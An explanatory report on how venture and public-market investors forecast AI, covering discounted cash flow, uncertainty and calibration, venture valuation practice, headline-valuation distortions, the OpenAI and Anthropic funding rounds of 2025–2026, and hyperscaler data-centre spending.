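# How investors forecast AI: setting and revising expectations in venture capital and public markets

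## What is an investor forecasting when investing in AI?

Investing in artificial intelligence (AI) means paying now for a share of what AI companies or their suppliers will earn later. Some investors buy stakes in young private companies, some buy shares on a stock exchange, and some lend to the firms that build data centres. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025, and a Goldman Sachs model for AI-related capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips) of about $765 billion in 2026. In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public, a record according to CBS News (*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

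Investors commit this money before anyone knows how capable AI will become, how fast it will spread or who will profit. Each purchase therefore rests on a forecast, and usually on several that depend on one another. When an investor writes these forecasts down, they form an investment thesis, which is a set of beliefs about the future that would make the investment profitable if they were true.

### The chain of forecasts

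An investor who believes that AI will change the world still has to make several more forecasts before concluding that shareholders will gain.

| Forecast | Question | One way to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What will AI systems be able to do, and when? | Progress comes much sooner or later than expected |
| Adoption | How many people and firms will use them for real work? | Firms run trials but do not change how they work |
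| Revenue | What will users pay? | Use grows while prices fall |
| Profit | What remains after chips, power and staff? | Hardware goes out of date faster than planned |
| Capture | Which company keeps the profit? | Rivals, suppliers or customers take it |
| Price | How much of this has the buyer already paid for? | The company does well, but the price assumed more |

Evidence for one link in the chain from AI exposure to shareholder returns is often weak evidence for the next. Wang and Chen point out that a job's exposure to AI does not mean that anyone has adopted AI for it, that adoption does not guarantee higher productivity, and that shareholders may not receive the gains from higher productivity. As an example, they cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which firms reported using AI widely but still struggling to move from pilot projects to value at scale.

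Small doubts about each link also add up to a large doubt about the whole thesis. If an investor gives each of the first five links an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The investor should therefore expect the thesis to fail, despite being fairly confident at every step. It may still be a good investment, since a one-in-three chance of a very large gain can be worth buying at a low enough price.

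Profit is hard to forecast in AI because so much of the cost is hardware bought up front. In Wang and Chen's simplified test, a year's AI revenue has to cover the cost of the equipment spread over its useful life, the running costs, and the return that investors require on their capital. Chips that cost $10 billion add $2 billion a year to costs if they last five years, and $3.3 billion if they last three. Forecasting a data centre's profit therefore requires forecasting how soon better chips will make its current ones uneconomic.

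### Right about the technology, wrong about the investment

Investors most easily overlook the last two links, capture and price. The American investor Warren Buffett discussed capture near the height of the dot-com boom in internet shares in the late 1990s. In *Mr. Buffett on the stock market*, Buffett and Loomis (1999) recalled that the United States had seen at least 2,000 makes of car, but only three American car companies remained by the 1990s. The country's airlines had collectively made no money between the dawn of aviation and 1992. An investor who correctly foresaw mass motoring and cheap flight could still have lost everything. Buffett concluded that investors should care less about how much an industry will grow or change society than about how durable a given company's advantage is.

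Buffett picked industries that suited his argument, but an estimate for the whole American economy is consistent with it. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimates that innovating firms captured about 2.2% (range 1.3% to 3.3%) of the benefit of innovation between 1948 and 2001, over and above a normal return on their investment. Most of the rest reached customers as lower prices. By this estimate, innovators kept roughly 7% of the gain in the first year, and Nordhaus assumed that imitation then eroded their share by about 20% a year.

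Nordhaus applied the result to the dot-com boom. If internet and computer firms could keep half or more of the gains from a burst of very fast productivity growth, their value should have risen by about $5.8 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they could keep only 7%, it should have risen by $410 billion. In a revised version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus blamed the boom in these shares on the fallacy in the title, which is presumably the mistake of forgetting that gold would be cheap if alchemists could make plenty of it.

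The 2.2% figure deserves some caution. In a commentary, Econlib (2004) found a small number unsurprising, since all corporate profits are only 10 or 15% of the economy, but could not follow the steps to 2.2% and doubted its precision. The figure is also an average. Nordhaus notes that drug companies seem to keep a substantial part of the value of new medicines, while farming has had rapid productivity growth without high profits for farmers. AI companies may differ just as widely. Wang and Chen see real scarcity profits at the makers of AI chips, where demand exceeds supply and customers find it hard to switch, but much weaker protection for applications that merely repackage another company's model. For firms that use AI, CFA Institute's *Repricing the AI Narrative* (2026) argues that competition tends to remove the extra revenue when every competitor can buy the same tools.

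Cisco, which makes networking equipment for the internet, shows that investors can forecast a company's growth correctly and still lose money by paying too high a price. In March 2000 it was briefly the most valuable company in the world, worth more than $500 billion. Cisco (2001) reported sales of $18.93 billion for its 2000 fiscal year, so investors were paying about $26 for each dollar of annual sales. They were right that the internet would need far more equipment and that Cisco would sell much of it. Cisco (2025) reported sales of $56.7 billion, three times as much. Yet the company's market value fell to around $60 billion by October 2002, and its shares took nearly 26 years to regain their high, as Estrada (2026) recounts in *‘Critical infrastructure for the AI era’*. They closed above it in December 2025, at $80.25, helped by a surge in spending on AI, according to Vlastelica and Reinicke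 (2025), in *Cisco Shares Finally Top Dot-Com Record After More Than 25 Years*. Only then did a buyer at the peak break even, not counting dividends or inflation.

### From future cash to a price today

To say that a price is too high, one needs a way to turn forecasts into a price. The standard method adds up the cash that an asset should bring its owner and reduces each year's amount for the wait and the risk:

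price = sum over all future years t of E[cash in year t] / (1 + r)^t

E[ ] is the expected amount, which is the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The discount rate r is the yearly return that investors require. For a company, the cash is usually free cash flow, which is the cash its operations bring in minus capital expenditure. Analysts call this method discounted cash flow (DCF). A reverse DCF starts with a price and works out the future cash flows that would justify it.

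Take a start-up with a one-in-four chance of paying its owners $400 in ten years' time, and otherwise nothing. The expected cash is $100, and its value today depends on r:

At 8%: 100 / 1.08^10 = $46
At 12%: 100 / 1.12^10 = $32

The value has dropped by 30% although nobody has changed their mind about the start-up. This is why Buffett compared interest rates to gravity. Between the end of 1964 and the end of 1981, the American economy grew by 370% before adjusting for inflation, while the Dow Jones share index barely moved, from 874.12 to 875.00. Buffett's main explanation was that the interest rate on long-term government bonds had risen from just over 4% to more than 15%. A fall in AI shares may likewise be mostly due to higher interest rates rather than lower expectations for AI.

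The further off a company's profits are, the more its valuation depends on forecasts for distant years. Analysts commonly forecast a few years in detail and then add a single figure, the terminal value, for all later years. CFA Institute observes that the terminal value often makes up most of the total, so slightly overestimating AI's long-run growth can distort the valuation.

Many investors plan to sell their stake rather than hold it for the cash the business will earn. A venture fund hopes to sell within several years, so its partners forecast what the next buyer will pay. Buffett imagined a group of people who own one business and sell each other pieces of it at ever higher prices. One of them may outsmart another, but the group can never take out more than the business earns.

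### Who makes the forecasts

The people involved in investing in AI forecast different things depending on their role. Pension funds and university endowments supply much of the capital for venture funds. Their managers mostly judge whom to trust with the money and leave the assessment of AI companies to others. Venture partners, who run the funds, ask whether a young company could become enormous, since a few investments produce most of a fund's gains. Analysts at banks and research firms publish estimates of listed companies' results, which are averaged to give the consensus estimate. Public-market fund managers compare such estimates with the share price to decide whether to buy.

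Company executives also forecast AI, and they use their forecasts to decide how much to spend on data centres. The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Their spending is imperfect evidence of what their executives believe. Wang and Chen describe part of it as defensive, because a cloud company that expects a poor return may still build rather than risk losing customers to a competitor that does.

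In May 2026, Cisco's executives, its investors and analysts at the research firm Morningstar all became more optimistic about the company, but the investors and analysts still disagreed about its value. Estrada reports that the executives announced a revenue forecast of up to $16.9 billion for the current quarter, above Wall Street's expectations, and raised their target for AI orders from $5 billion to $9 billion. The shares rose by more than 13% and reached a record $119.36. Morningstar raised its estimate of a share's value from $75 to $90, still about a quarter below the market price.

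### Private and public markets

How such disagreement affects a price depends on where the shares trade. A private company's shares get a new price mainly when it raises money, which may happen only every few months or years. A handful of investors negotiate that price, and outsiders seldom see the terms. Wang and Chen list the quality of revenue, commitments to buy computing power and deals with related companies among the things that are often opaque at developers of large AI models.

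Sceptics have little influence on the price of a private company. In a public market they can sell short, which means borrowing a share, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. This is rarely possible in a private market, so sceptics can usually only decline to invest. Wang and Chen draw on economic theory from the 1970s which shows that optimists can set the price when pessimists cannot act on their views. A private valuation is therefore closer to the opinion of the keenest buyers than to the average opinion.

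Public share prices change by the second, and many more people can invest. Anthropic moved from private to public markets on 19 November 2026, with up to 20% of the shares on offer set aside for members of the public, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). The listing price was $83. Trading opened at $111.50, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares ended the day at just over $97, while American share indexes hit seven-month lows. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a much lower value for the company at the close. The share price had fallen by only 13% since the opening, so Bhuiyan and Constantin must have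 counted the shares differently. It is hard to believe that Anthropic's prospects over the coming decades changed by 13% within a day, but the set of people trading had changed, and so had the mood of the wider market.

Continuous trading does not guarantee a sensible price. Cisco was a public company in March 2000, when the dot-com bubble peaked. Wang and Chen cite research that found limits on short selling affected internet shares in the dot-com years, even though those shares traded on public exchanges.

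### Risk, uncertainty and calibration

The present-value formula requires probabilities, and it is not obvious where an AI investor could get them. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty. He used "risk" for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases. An insurer cannot tell whose house will burn down, but has records that show roughly how many will. Knight used "uncertainty" where nobody can form such a group, because the situation is "in a high degree unique". A machine that could do most office work would be an example, since there are no earlier cases to consult. Later writers speak of deep uncertainty when people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. Knight also allowed for outcomes that nobody had listed, since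 he thought some events were so revolutionary that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement.

Knight thought that people still use odds in such situations. Someone facing a single decision expresses an opinion as a fraction, a number of successes out of a number of trials, and then treats it like any other probability. The one-in-four chance for the start-up above is an estimate of this kind. The investor uses it in the formula exactly as an insurer would use its own figure, but with far less evidence to support it.

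Such numbers can still be tested, though only to a limited extent. Knight suggested grouping one person's judgements, because luck partly cancels out over many decisions and the quality of the judgement becomes clearer. Forecasters now do something similar when they measure calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated investor gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, about 70 of them should occur. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful, because someone who gives every start-up the average chance of success may be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between them.

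The test also needs many forecasts with known results. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) judged the forecasts of Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on events, to be "well-calibrated". They could do this because inflation figures and interest-rate decisions come out many times a year. Whether AI will repay the money now going into data centres can be answered only once, years from now. Forecasts of next year's revenue or test scores can be checked sooner, and researchers have scored some of them.

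### Why a price is not a probability

Prices pool the views of many people with money at stake, so they might avoid the problem. A contract on Kalshi pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 25 cents naturally suggests that traders see a 25% chance of the event.

That reading ignores when people most value a dollar and what they want in return for waiting. Suppose everyone agrees that a severe slump within a year has a 20% chance. A dollar is worth more to people in a slump, when their jobs and savings are in danger, so suppose they value it at 1.3 times as much as a dollar on average. They also want 4% a year for waiting. The contract then costs 0.20 × 1.3 / 1.04, or 25 cents, though nobody believes the chance is 25%. If a contract instead pays out in good times, when an extra dollar matters less, its price would be below the event's probability.

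Economists call the weights in such prices risk-neutral or market-based probabilities. *Market-Based Probabilities*, by Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues, recommends them to policymakers because they include how valuable resources will be in each possible future. That same feature makes them misleading for someone who only wants to know what is likely. D'Amico, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, warned in an interview with the financial news service MNI against using raw market quotes on interest rates without first separating the true expectation from the risk premium, the extra return that investors demand for bearing risk.

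Diercks and colleagues note that surveys avoid the premium because respondents stake no money on their answers. But surveys quickly go out of date. Over short periods, the difference between surveys and market prices may not matter much. About 150 days before interest-rate decisions, the Kalshi forecasts in their study had errors very similar to those of professional forecasters in a survey. AI shares, however, are claims on cash over decades, so the allowance for risk and waiting compounds. Raising the discount rate from 8% to 9% takes about 9% off the value of cash due in ten years and 24% off that of cash due in thirty. Inferring buyers' beliefs about AI from a share price therefore requires an assumption about the discount rate they had in mind.

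## How do venture investors arrive at a thesis about AI?

A venture investor's thesis about AI is mainly a view of how large a start-up could become before the investor exits, and how likely that is. A venture fund usually has a life of about ten years, so its partners need an exit within that time, either by selling the start-up to another company or by listing it on a stock exchange. Discounting future cash is of little help because the start-up may have only three founders, a demonstration and a plan to train a new AI model, which leaves hardly any cash to forecast.

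Much of what economists know about these decisions comes from one large survey. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) reports answers from 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. The survey ran from November 2015 to March 2016 (National Bureau of Economic Research, *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?*, 2016), well before the present AI boom. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues, 2026) draws on 30 interviews with people at venture firms between May and December 2025. It selected heavy users of AI tools and studied how firms use those tools rather than what they expect of AI. Even so, the interviewees described decisions much as the earlier survey did.

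### From a market story to a shortlist

A thesis usually starts with a story about a market in which software takes over some kind of work, customers pay for it, and one or two companies end up with most of the business. Investors can put rough numbers on such a story, but assumptions that all seem reasonable can lead to very different valuations. Suppose clients in some country spend $50 billion a year on routine legal documents. An AI company that wins a fifth of this work at half the old price has annual sales of $5 billion, and if it is valued at ten times its sales, it is worth $50 billion. If it wins only a tenth of the work at the same reduced price and is valued at five times its sales, it is worth $12.5 billion.

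Many investors judge a company without forecasting its finances. Gompers and colleagues also interviewed 29 venture capitalists, and several, especially early-stage investors in the San Francisco Bay Area, built no formal revenue model, though they still wanted to understand how a company would eventually make money.

Ginger Chambless of the bank J.P. Morgan describes two strategies for investing in AI in the second-quarter report by PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a joint publication of the data firm PitchBook and America's National Venture Capital Association. Some firms hold a few very large stakes in developers of the most advanced models, which she compares to financing private infrastructure. Others spread their money over many young companies that build products with AI. The first strategy pays best if the model developers keep most of the profit, and the second if competition among developers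 leaves most of it to the companies that use their models. In the same report, Nisha Dua, a partner at the venture firm BBG Ventures, warns that many investors are backing a "commodity middle" of general-purpose tools and products that add little to other companies' models.

Once a firm has a story, it looks for companies that fit. The average firm in the survey screened 200 companies a year and invested in four. More than 30% of its deals came through professional networks and another 20% from other investors, while only 10% came from companies that approached the firm. AI tools have since widened the search. One firm told Hellmann and colleagues that its system goes through about a thousand leads a week and keeps a few dozen.

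A wider search can still miss the companies that matter most. Hellmann and colleagues cite a study by Bonelli, which found that venture firms that adopted AI tools moved towards start-ups resembling past successes. The firms got better at predicting which companies would raise more money, but worse at finding those with breakthrough innovations. Some interviewees knew of this danger and kept their filters loose, accepting more bad candidates to avoid missing an unusual good one.

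### Judging the team

In the survey, 47% of firms named the management team as the most important factor in choosing an investment, while 37% named the business model, product, market or industry. Early-stage investors chose the team more often (53%) than late-stage investors did (39%). Healthcare investors chose the product slightly more often than the team, possibly because a drug candidate can be tested on its own merits at a stage when a software company has little to assess besides its founders.

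The case for backing people is that they can change a plan that fails. Gompers and colleagues counter with earlier research in which only about a third of venture-backed companies still had a founder as chief executive when they went public. Their survey respondents credited the team with success in 96% of cases and blamed it for failure in 92%, but these are investors' own explanations of how their investments turned out, and more than half of them also cited luck. The survey doesn't establish whether investors can tell good teams from bad ones.

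In AI, the team may matter even more. PitchBook-NVCA notes that people who can build the most advanced systems are scarce and concentrated around San Francisco. An investor who believes only a few dozen people can do this work may base most of the thesis on a company's ability to hire them.

Judgements about people leave much room for instinct, and 44% of respondents said they often make investment decisions by gut feeling. Hellmann's interviewees described gut feeling more as recognising patterns from long experience than as emotion. Such experience is useful only if investors learn from the results of earlier decisions, but just 11% of the firms in the older survey analysed their past investments quantitatively. A few firms interviewed in 2025 had begun to record partners' reasons and confidence and compare them with results. Nearly all the firms interviewed that year left the final decision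 to a committee of human partners. In one exception, the committee consisted of two partners and an AI model, and it considered a deal only if the model's assessment was favourable.

### Setting a price

The investor and the company then agree on a valuation. The pre-money valuation is the company's value before the investment, and the post-money valuation includes the investment. An investor who pays $20 million for a fifth of a company values it at $100 million post-money, or $80 million pre-money.

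Investors often do this calculation in reverse. About half of the firms in the survey, and 63% of early-stage ones, set the valuation from the amount invested and the share they wanted to own. If a start-up needs $20 million and the fund wants a 20% stake, the valuation is $100 million, whatever anyone expects the company to earn. Journalists may then report that figure as an estimate of what the company is worth.

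Relatively few firms used the methods from finance textbooks. Only 22% calculated net present value, which is the discounted value of future cash minus the price paid. The most popular measure, used by 63%, was how many times over they would get their money back. A fifth of the firms, and 31% of early-stage investors, did not forecast cash flows. Those that did typically looked three or four years ahead. The firms had reason to be wary of forecasts, since they reported that only 28% of their companies met their projections.

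The firms also required returns averaging 31% a year, which would turn each dollar into about $8.70 over eight years. Gompers and colleagues suggest that early-stage investors may apply such rates to a scenario in which the company succeeds. If one such company in three succeeds and the others return nothing, the average is $2.90 per dollar invested, or roughly 14% a year. The present-value formula accounts for the chance of failure by lowering the expected cash. These investors appear to account for it by raising the required return instead, so it would be a mistake to read 31% as their discount rate.

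When asked what determines the valuation they offer, 86% of firms mentioned the exit they expect and 80% mentioned the prices of comparable companies. Because firms make these comparisons, the price of one company can affect many others. According to PitchBook-NVCA, the largest AI valuations now set the standard for companies at every stage. In the first half of 2026, the median pre-money valuation in a Series A, typically the first large round after seed money, was $83 million for AI companies and $44 million for others. In Series D and later rounds, the median was $4.25 billion for AI companies and $644 million for others.

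### A small chance of an enormous gain

Venture returns follow a power law, meaning that a few investments produce most of a fund's gains. Exits, the sales and listings of companies, show the same pattern. American venture-backed exits came to $347.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* (2026), and the five largest made up 86.6% of that total. In June, just after the rocket and AI company SpaceX listed at $1.7 trillion, PitchBook-NVCA expected its exit and those of Anthropic and OpenAI to generate more value together than all other American venture-backed exits since 2000.

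Because of this pattern, an investor can expect most investments to fail and still make money. Suppose a fund buys shares in an AI company at a valuation of $1 billion. There is some chance that the company will be worth $50 billion at exit, and otherwise the shares become worthless. Before then, the company will sell new shares in later rounds, which reduces the fund's percentage by 40%. Economists call this dilution. The expected multiple of the money invested is

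chance of success × (exit value / entry value) × share kept

| Chance of a $50 billion exit | Without dilution | After 40% dilution |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 times the money | 3.0 times |
| 3% | 1.5 times | 0.9 times |

At a 10% probability, the fund can expect to triple its money over eight years, an attractive return of about 15% a year. It breaks even at 3.3%, so at 3% it should expect to lose money. The decision therefore depends on whether the probability is closer to 3% or 10%, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that.

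Investors learn only slowly from experience which estimate of the probability of success was right. If the fund makes 30 such investments of $10 million each, and each success returns $300 million, two successes double its investors' money. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of exactly two successes is 23% when the true probability is 10%, and 17% when it is 3%. Partners who get this result have therefore learned very little about which probability was right. AI investments provide less evidence than 30 independent trials would, because a single disappointment about the technology could sink many of them at once.

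Power-law returns also affect how partners make decisions. A failed investment loses at most the money put in, whereas missing a successful one can mean forgoing a gain 30 times as large. Yet a company that could become enormous may look foolish to most of the people who assess it. Hellmann and colleagues cite research on "championing rules", which let one partner make an early-stage investment without a majority of the committee, and a study of venture competitions in which start-ups that divided the judges did better later. Such rules give the fund more chances to back an outlier, but they also let through one enthusiastic partner's mistakes.

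The same reasoning can seem to justify almost any price, because an investor can always imagine a larger success. But the entry price matters as much as the probability. At an entry valuation of $2 billion, even the 10% chance yields only 1.5 times the money after dilution. PitchBook-NVCA concludes that even if AI succeeds, a few companies will produce most of the returns, and investors who have paid high prices for a wide range of companies in the present boom will lose money on many of them.

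### Paying in stages

Venture investors can rely less on a probability they can't measure by investing in stages. A start-up raises enough to reach its next milestone, and investors then decide whether to continue funding it. Economists compare the first payment to buying an option, which is a right but not an obligation to do something later.

A hypothetical company needs $10 million to build a prototype and another $90 million to bring it to market. The prototype has a 20% chance of working. If it works, the investors' stake will be worth $400 million. Otherwise the stake will be worth nothing. For simplicity, the example leaves out the cost of waiting.

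Pay everything now: 0.20 × 400 − 100 = −$20 million
Pay in stages: −10 + 0.20 × (400 − 90) = +$52 million

The chance of success and the size of the prize are the same in both cases. The $72 million difference arises because the investors save $90 million in the 80% of cases where the prototype fails. They can make the first payment without a firm opinion about AI's distant future, as long as they believe that they will learn something from the prototype and that they will stop if the results are bad.

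Contracts protect part of this option. Gompers and colleagues found that investors are fairly inflexible about pro rata rights, which allow them to buy enough shares in a later round to keep their percentage of the company. These rights are weaker than ordinary share options because the investor pays the new round's price rather than one fixed in advance, so they are worth most when outsiders cannot invest at all. They can also be expensive to use. Anyone who owned 1% of Anthropic before its $65 billion round in 2026 had to invest about $650 million to keep that share, more than most venture funds have in total.

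Staging also works less well when the stages are large and close together. PitchBook-NVCA reports that the time between rounds has shortened, especially for AI companies. If a company raises again after three months, its investors have seen little new evidence, and the main new information may be that another investor is willing to pay more.

### Why a headline valuation overstates what a company is worth

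Each round produces a headline figure, usually the post-money valuation, which is the price per share in that round multiplied by the total number of shares. Gornall and Strebulaev, who co-wrote the survey, have objected in separate work that this calculation treats all shares as equally valuable. Venture investors normally buy preferred shares, which carry rights that the ordinary shares of founders and employees lack. The most common is a liquidation preference, the right to get the investment back before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company is sold cheaply.

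If investors pay $100 million for preferred shares that make up 10% of a company, the headline valuation is $1 billion. At exit, they can take either 10% of the proceeds or their $100 million back, to the extent the proceeds cover it.

| Outcome | Chance | Company sells for | Investors receive | Everyone else receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | $3 billion | $300 million | $2.7 billion |
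| Cheap sale | 40% | $100 million | $100 million | nothing |
| Failure | 40% | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Expected value | | $640 million | $100 million | $540 million |

The investors have paid a fair price, since they can expect to receive $100 million. But the company is worth $640 million, so the headline valuation is 56% too high. The ordinary shares are worth only 60% of what that valuation implies, which matters to an employee who accepts them in place of salary.

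The error in real valuations depends on the contract and on the chance of a poor outcome. The preference is worth little in a company that will almost certainly grow, and preferred shares generally convert to ordinary shares when a company lists. Stronger protection, such as a right to twice the investment, would widen the gap. In the PitchBook-NVCA report, Chambless notes that undisclosed terms remain unusually common among start-ups without a strong AI story, and that they often accompany extra investor protection or a flat or falling valuation. A company can avoid the embarrassment of a lower headline price by offering investors better terms.

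Many large AI rounds arrive in instalments or include money that investors had already promised. PitchBook-NVCA gives the example of Anthropic's $65 billion round, of which $15 billion was an earlier commitment. The post-money valuation is usually based on the highest price in the round, though some of the investors paid less.

Headline valuations also go out of date. In its report for the end of 2025, PitchBook-NVCA (2026) found that 41% of unicorns (private companies valued at more than $1 billion) had not raised money since at least 2022, so their official valuations may date from an earlier boom. Resale prices for existing shares are more recent. Shares in companies that last raised money in 2021 resold at a discount of 59.1%, according to Dina (2026), in *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*. NVCA put the combined value of 992 unicorns at $5.7 trillion in the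 third quarter of 2026, but sellers probably could not have obtained anything close to that.

### OpenAI and Anthropic, round by round

The valuations of the two best-known AI developers have risen quickly since autumn 2025. The Star's *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (2025) reports that Anthropic raised $13 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and that OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in early October. An article carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC (2025) puts Anthropic's valuation at the time at $183 billion. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) lists rounds of $122 billion for OpenAI and $30 billion for Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. PitchBook-NVCA is the source for valuations in the first half of 2026.

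| Company | Date | New money | Valuation after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Third quarter 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| Anthropic | First quarter 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | – | $500 billion |
| OpenAI | First quarter 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | $11 billion so far | $1.25 trillion |

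Part of each increase is the cash that new investors put in. The gain to existing shareholders is the rise from the valuation just after one round to the valuation just before the next. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion after its first round of 2026 and $900 billion before its second, so its shares rose by about 137% in three months. PitchBook-NVCA's figure of 157.1% is higher because it compares the valuations before each round, and so counts the $30 billion raised in the first as a gain. Excluding new cash in the same way, OpenAI's shares rose by about 46% between October 2025 and its $122 billion round.

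The May round valued Anthropic above OpenAI for the first time in this series. Anthropic's share price rose much faster over those three months than most investors could have raised their forecasts of cash flows decades away, unless they had learned something important about the company. Outsiders cannot tell from the price alone how much of the rise came from better prospects and how much from more eager buyers.

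OpenAI's valuation rose in its latest funding round, but by less than the company had wanted. In October it settled on $1.25 trillion for a round of up to $30 billion from investors in the United Arab Emirates and the fund manager Coatue, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. Sources described the money as a bridge to a stock market listing. OpenAI had closed the first $11 billion by early November, according to a Reuters report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026).

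### How few companies receive the money

These rounds make up a large part of venture investment. *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (Riley, 2026) uses data from the firm Crunchbase to report that start-ups worldwide raised a record $510 billion in the first half of 2026, of which OpenAI and Anthropic took $217 billion, or 43%. In the United States, PitchBook-NVCA counted $412.7 billion over the same months, more than in all of 2025, with 86% going to AI companies. The two sets of figures overlap, so they should not be added.

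Funding was most concentrated in the first quarter. American companies raised $267.2 billion, and five of them received $195.6 billion, or 73%, according to the first-quarter report by PitchBook-NVCA (2026). The other deals totaled $71.6 billion, slightly less than the 2025 quarterly average of about $80 billion, which includes that year's large deals. The ten largest deals of 2025 took 38.9% of that year's capital, according to PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025).

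Most of the boom in American venture investment consists of very large rounds on top of a fairly steady flow of smaller ones. Deals under $100 million totaled $51.4 billion in the first half of 2026, close to the 2025 average of about $53 billion per half-year. Their share of all venture investment fell from 33.1% in 2025 to 12.5% because the total grew. A record total is therefore better evidence of what a few investors expect of a few companies than of whether investors in general have become more optimistic about start-ups.

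Venture funding was spread across more companies in the third quarter. According to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026), Crunchbase's worldwide total fell 25% from the second quarter, to $159 billion, and AI received $102 billion of that, or 64%. A record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more, but together they raised only about a third of the total. The largest rounds, $5 billion each, went to the data company Databricks and the AI developer Safe Superintelligence. Half the capital went to companies founded since 2022, which have had little time to show whether the theses behind them are right.

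Venture fundraising is also becoming more concentrated. According to NVCA, American funds raised $108.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and the 6% of funds with at least $500 million took 78.1% of it. Over the same period, American start-ups received $515.8 billion, almost five times as much as the funds raised. Some of the difference was money that funds had raised in earlier years. Much of the rest probably came from investors outside the venture industry, such as OpenAI's Emirati backers. These investors may have different theses and invest over longer periods than a ten-year fund.

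## How are AI shares valued, and what future does a price imply?

Analysts of listed companies have more information than a venture investor assessing an early startup. Listed companies publish accounts every quarter, and their executives often give guidance, a public forecast of the company's sales or spending. Analysts estimate revenue and profit for the next two or three years. Most then multiply the estimated profit by a price-to-earnings ratio (P/E), which is the share price divided by the company's yearly profit per share, and few forecast cash for decades ahead. A trailing P/E uses last year's profit, and a forward P/E uses the profit that analysts expect over the coming year.

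A P/E is a shortened form of discounted cash flow. If a company pays all its profit to shareholders, and that profit grows at a steady rate g for ever, the sum of the discounted payments simplifies to

price = next year's profit / (r − g)

With a required return r of 9%, the shares are worth 25 times next year's profit if growth is 5%, but about 17 times if growth is 3%. An analyst who multiplies profit by 25 is therefore making a forecast about the distant future, even if the forecast isn't stated. Companies have to reinvest part of their profit to grow, so a given P/E requires more growth than this formula suggests.

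### A chipmaker depends on its customers' plans

To estimate a chipmaker's sales, an analyst can start with what its customers plan to spend. Suppose they plan to spend $1 trillion on data centres next year, and half of that will go on AI chips. A chipmaker with 70% of the market would sell $350 billion worth. But if factories and memory suppliers can support only $300 billion of sales, the analyst uses that figure and moves the remaining orders to the following year. At a profit margin of 50%, the company would earn $150 billion on those sales, or $105 billion if competition pushes the margin down to 35%.

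Profit margins are especially hard to forecast during a shortage. *AI: Valuation signals* (Wu, 2026), a note for the wealth-management arm of the bank RBC, reports that makers of chips and memory have so far taken an outsized share of the boom's profits. Hardware industries also have a long history of steep falls after demand peaks. Investors must therefore judge whether today's profits will last or disappear once supply catches up.

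Chip sales can also fall while the use of AI is still growing. Suppose customers own 100 units of computing equipment, replace a fifth of it each year, and expand their capacity by half this year. They buy 70 units and end the year with 150. If they expand by only 20% the next year, they need 30 units for growth and 30 for replacement, so the chipmaker's sales fall by 14%, to 60 units.

### What five large companies plan to spend

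A few companies account for most of those customers' spending. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses capital expenditure at the five largest spenders to infer how much growth would justify the investment. The forecasts date from June 2026.

| Capital expenditure, $ billion | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
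| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 |
| 2026 forecast | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 |
| 2027 estimate | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 |

The total barely changed in 2023, then grew by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and the forecast for 2026 implies a rise of 98%. It is a rough measure of spending on AI, because it includes Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and the companies use different financial years and definitions. It also leaves out private companies and neoclouds, which are newer companies that buy AI chips, often with borrowed money, and rent out access to them. Elon Musk's company xAI and four neoclouds spent about $38 billion in 2025.

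The 2026 figures mostly come from company guidance, but no company had issued formal guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's figures from other disclosures. At Microsoft, for example, they looked at signed leases that had not yet begun, which rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. For Amazon they used its agreements to supply computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic, and for Oracle a revenue target of $90 billion for its 2027 fiscal year, up from $67 billion.

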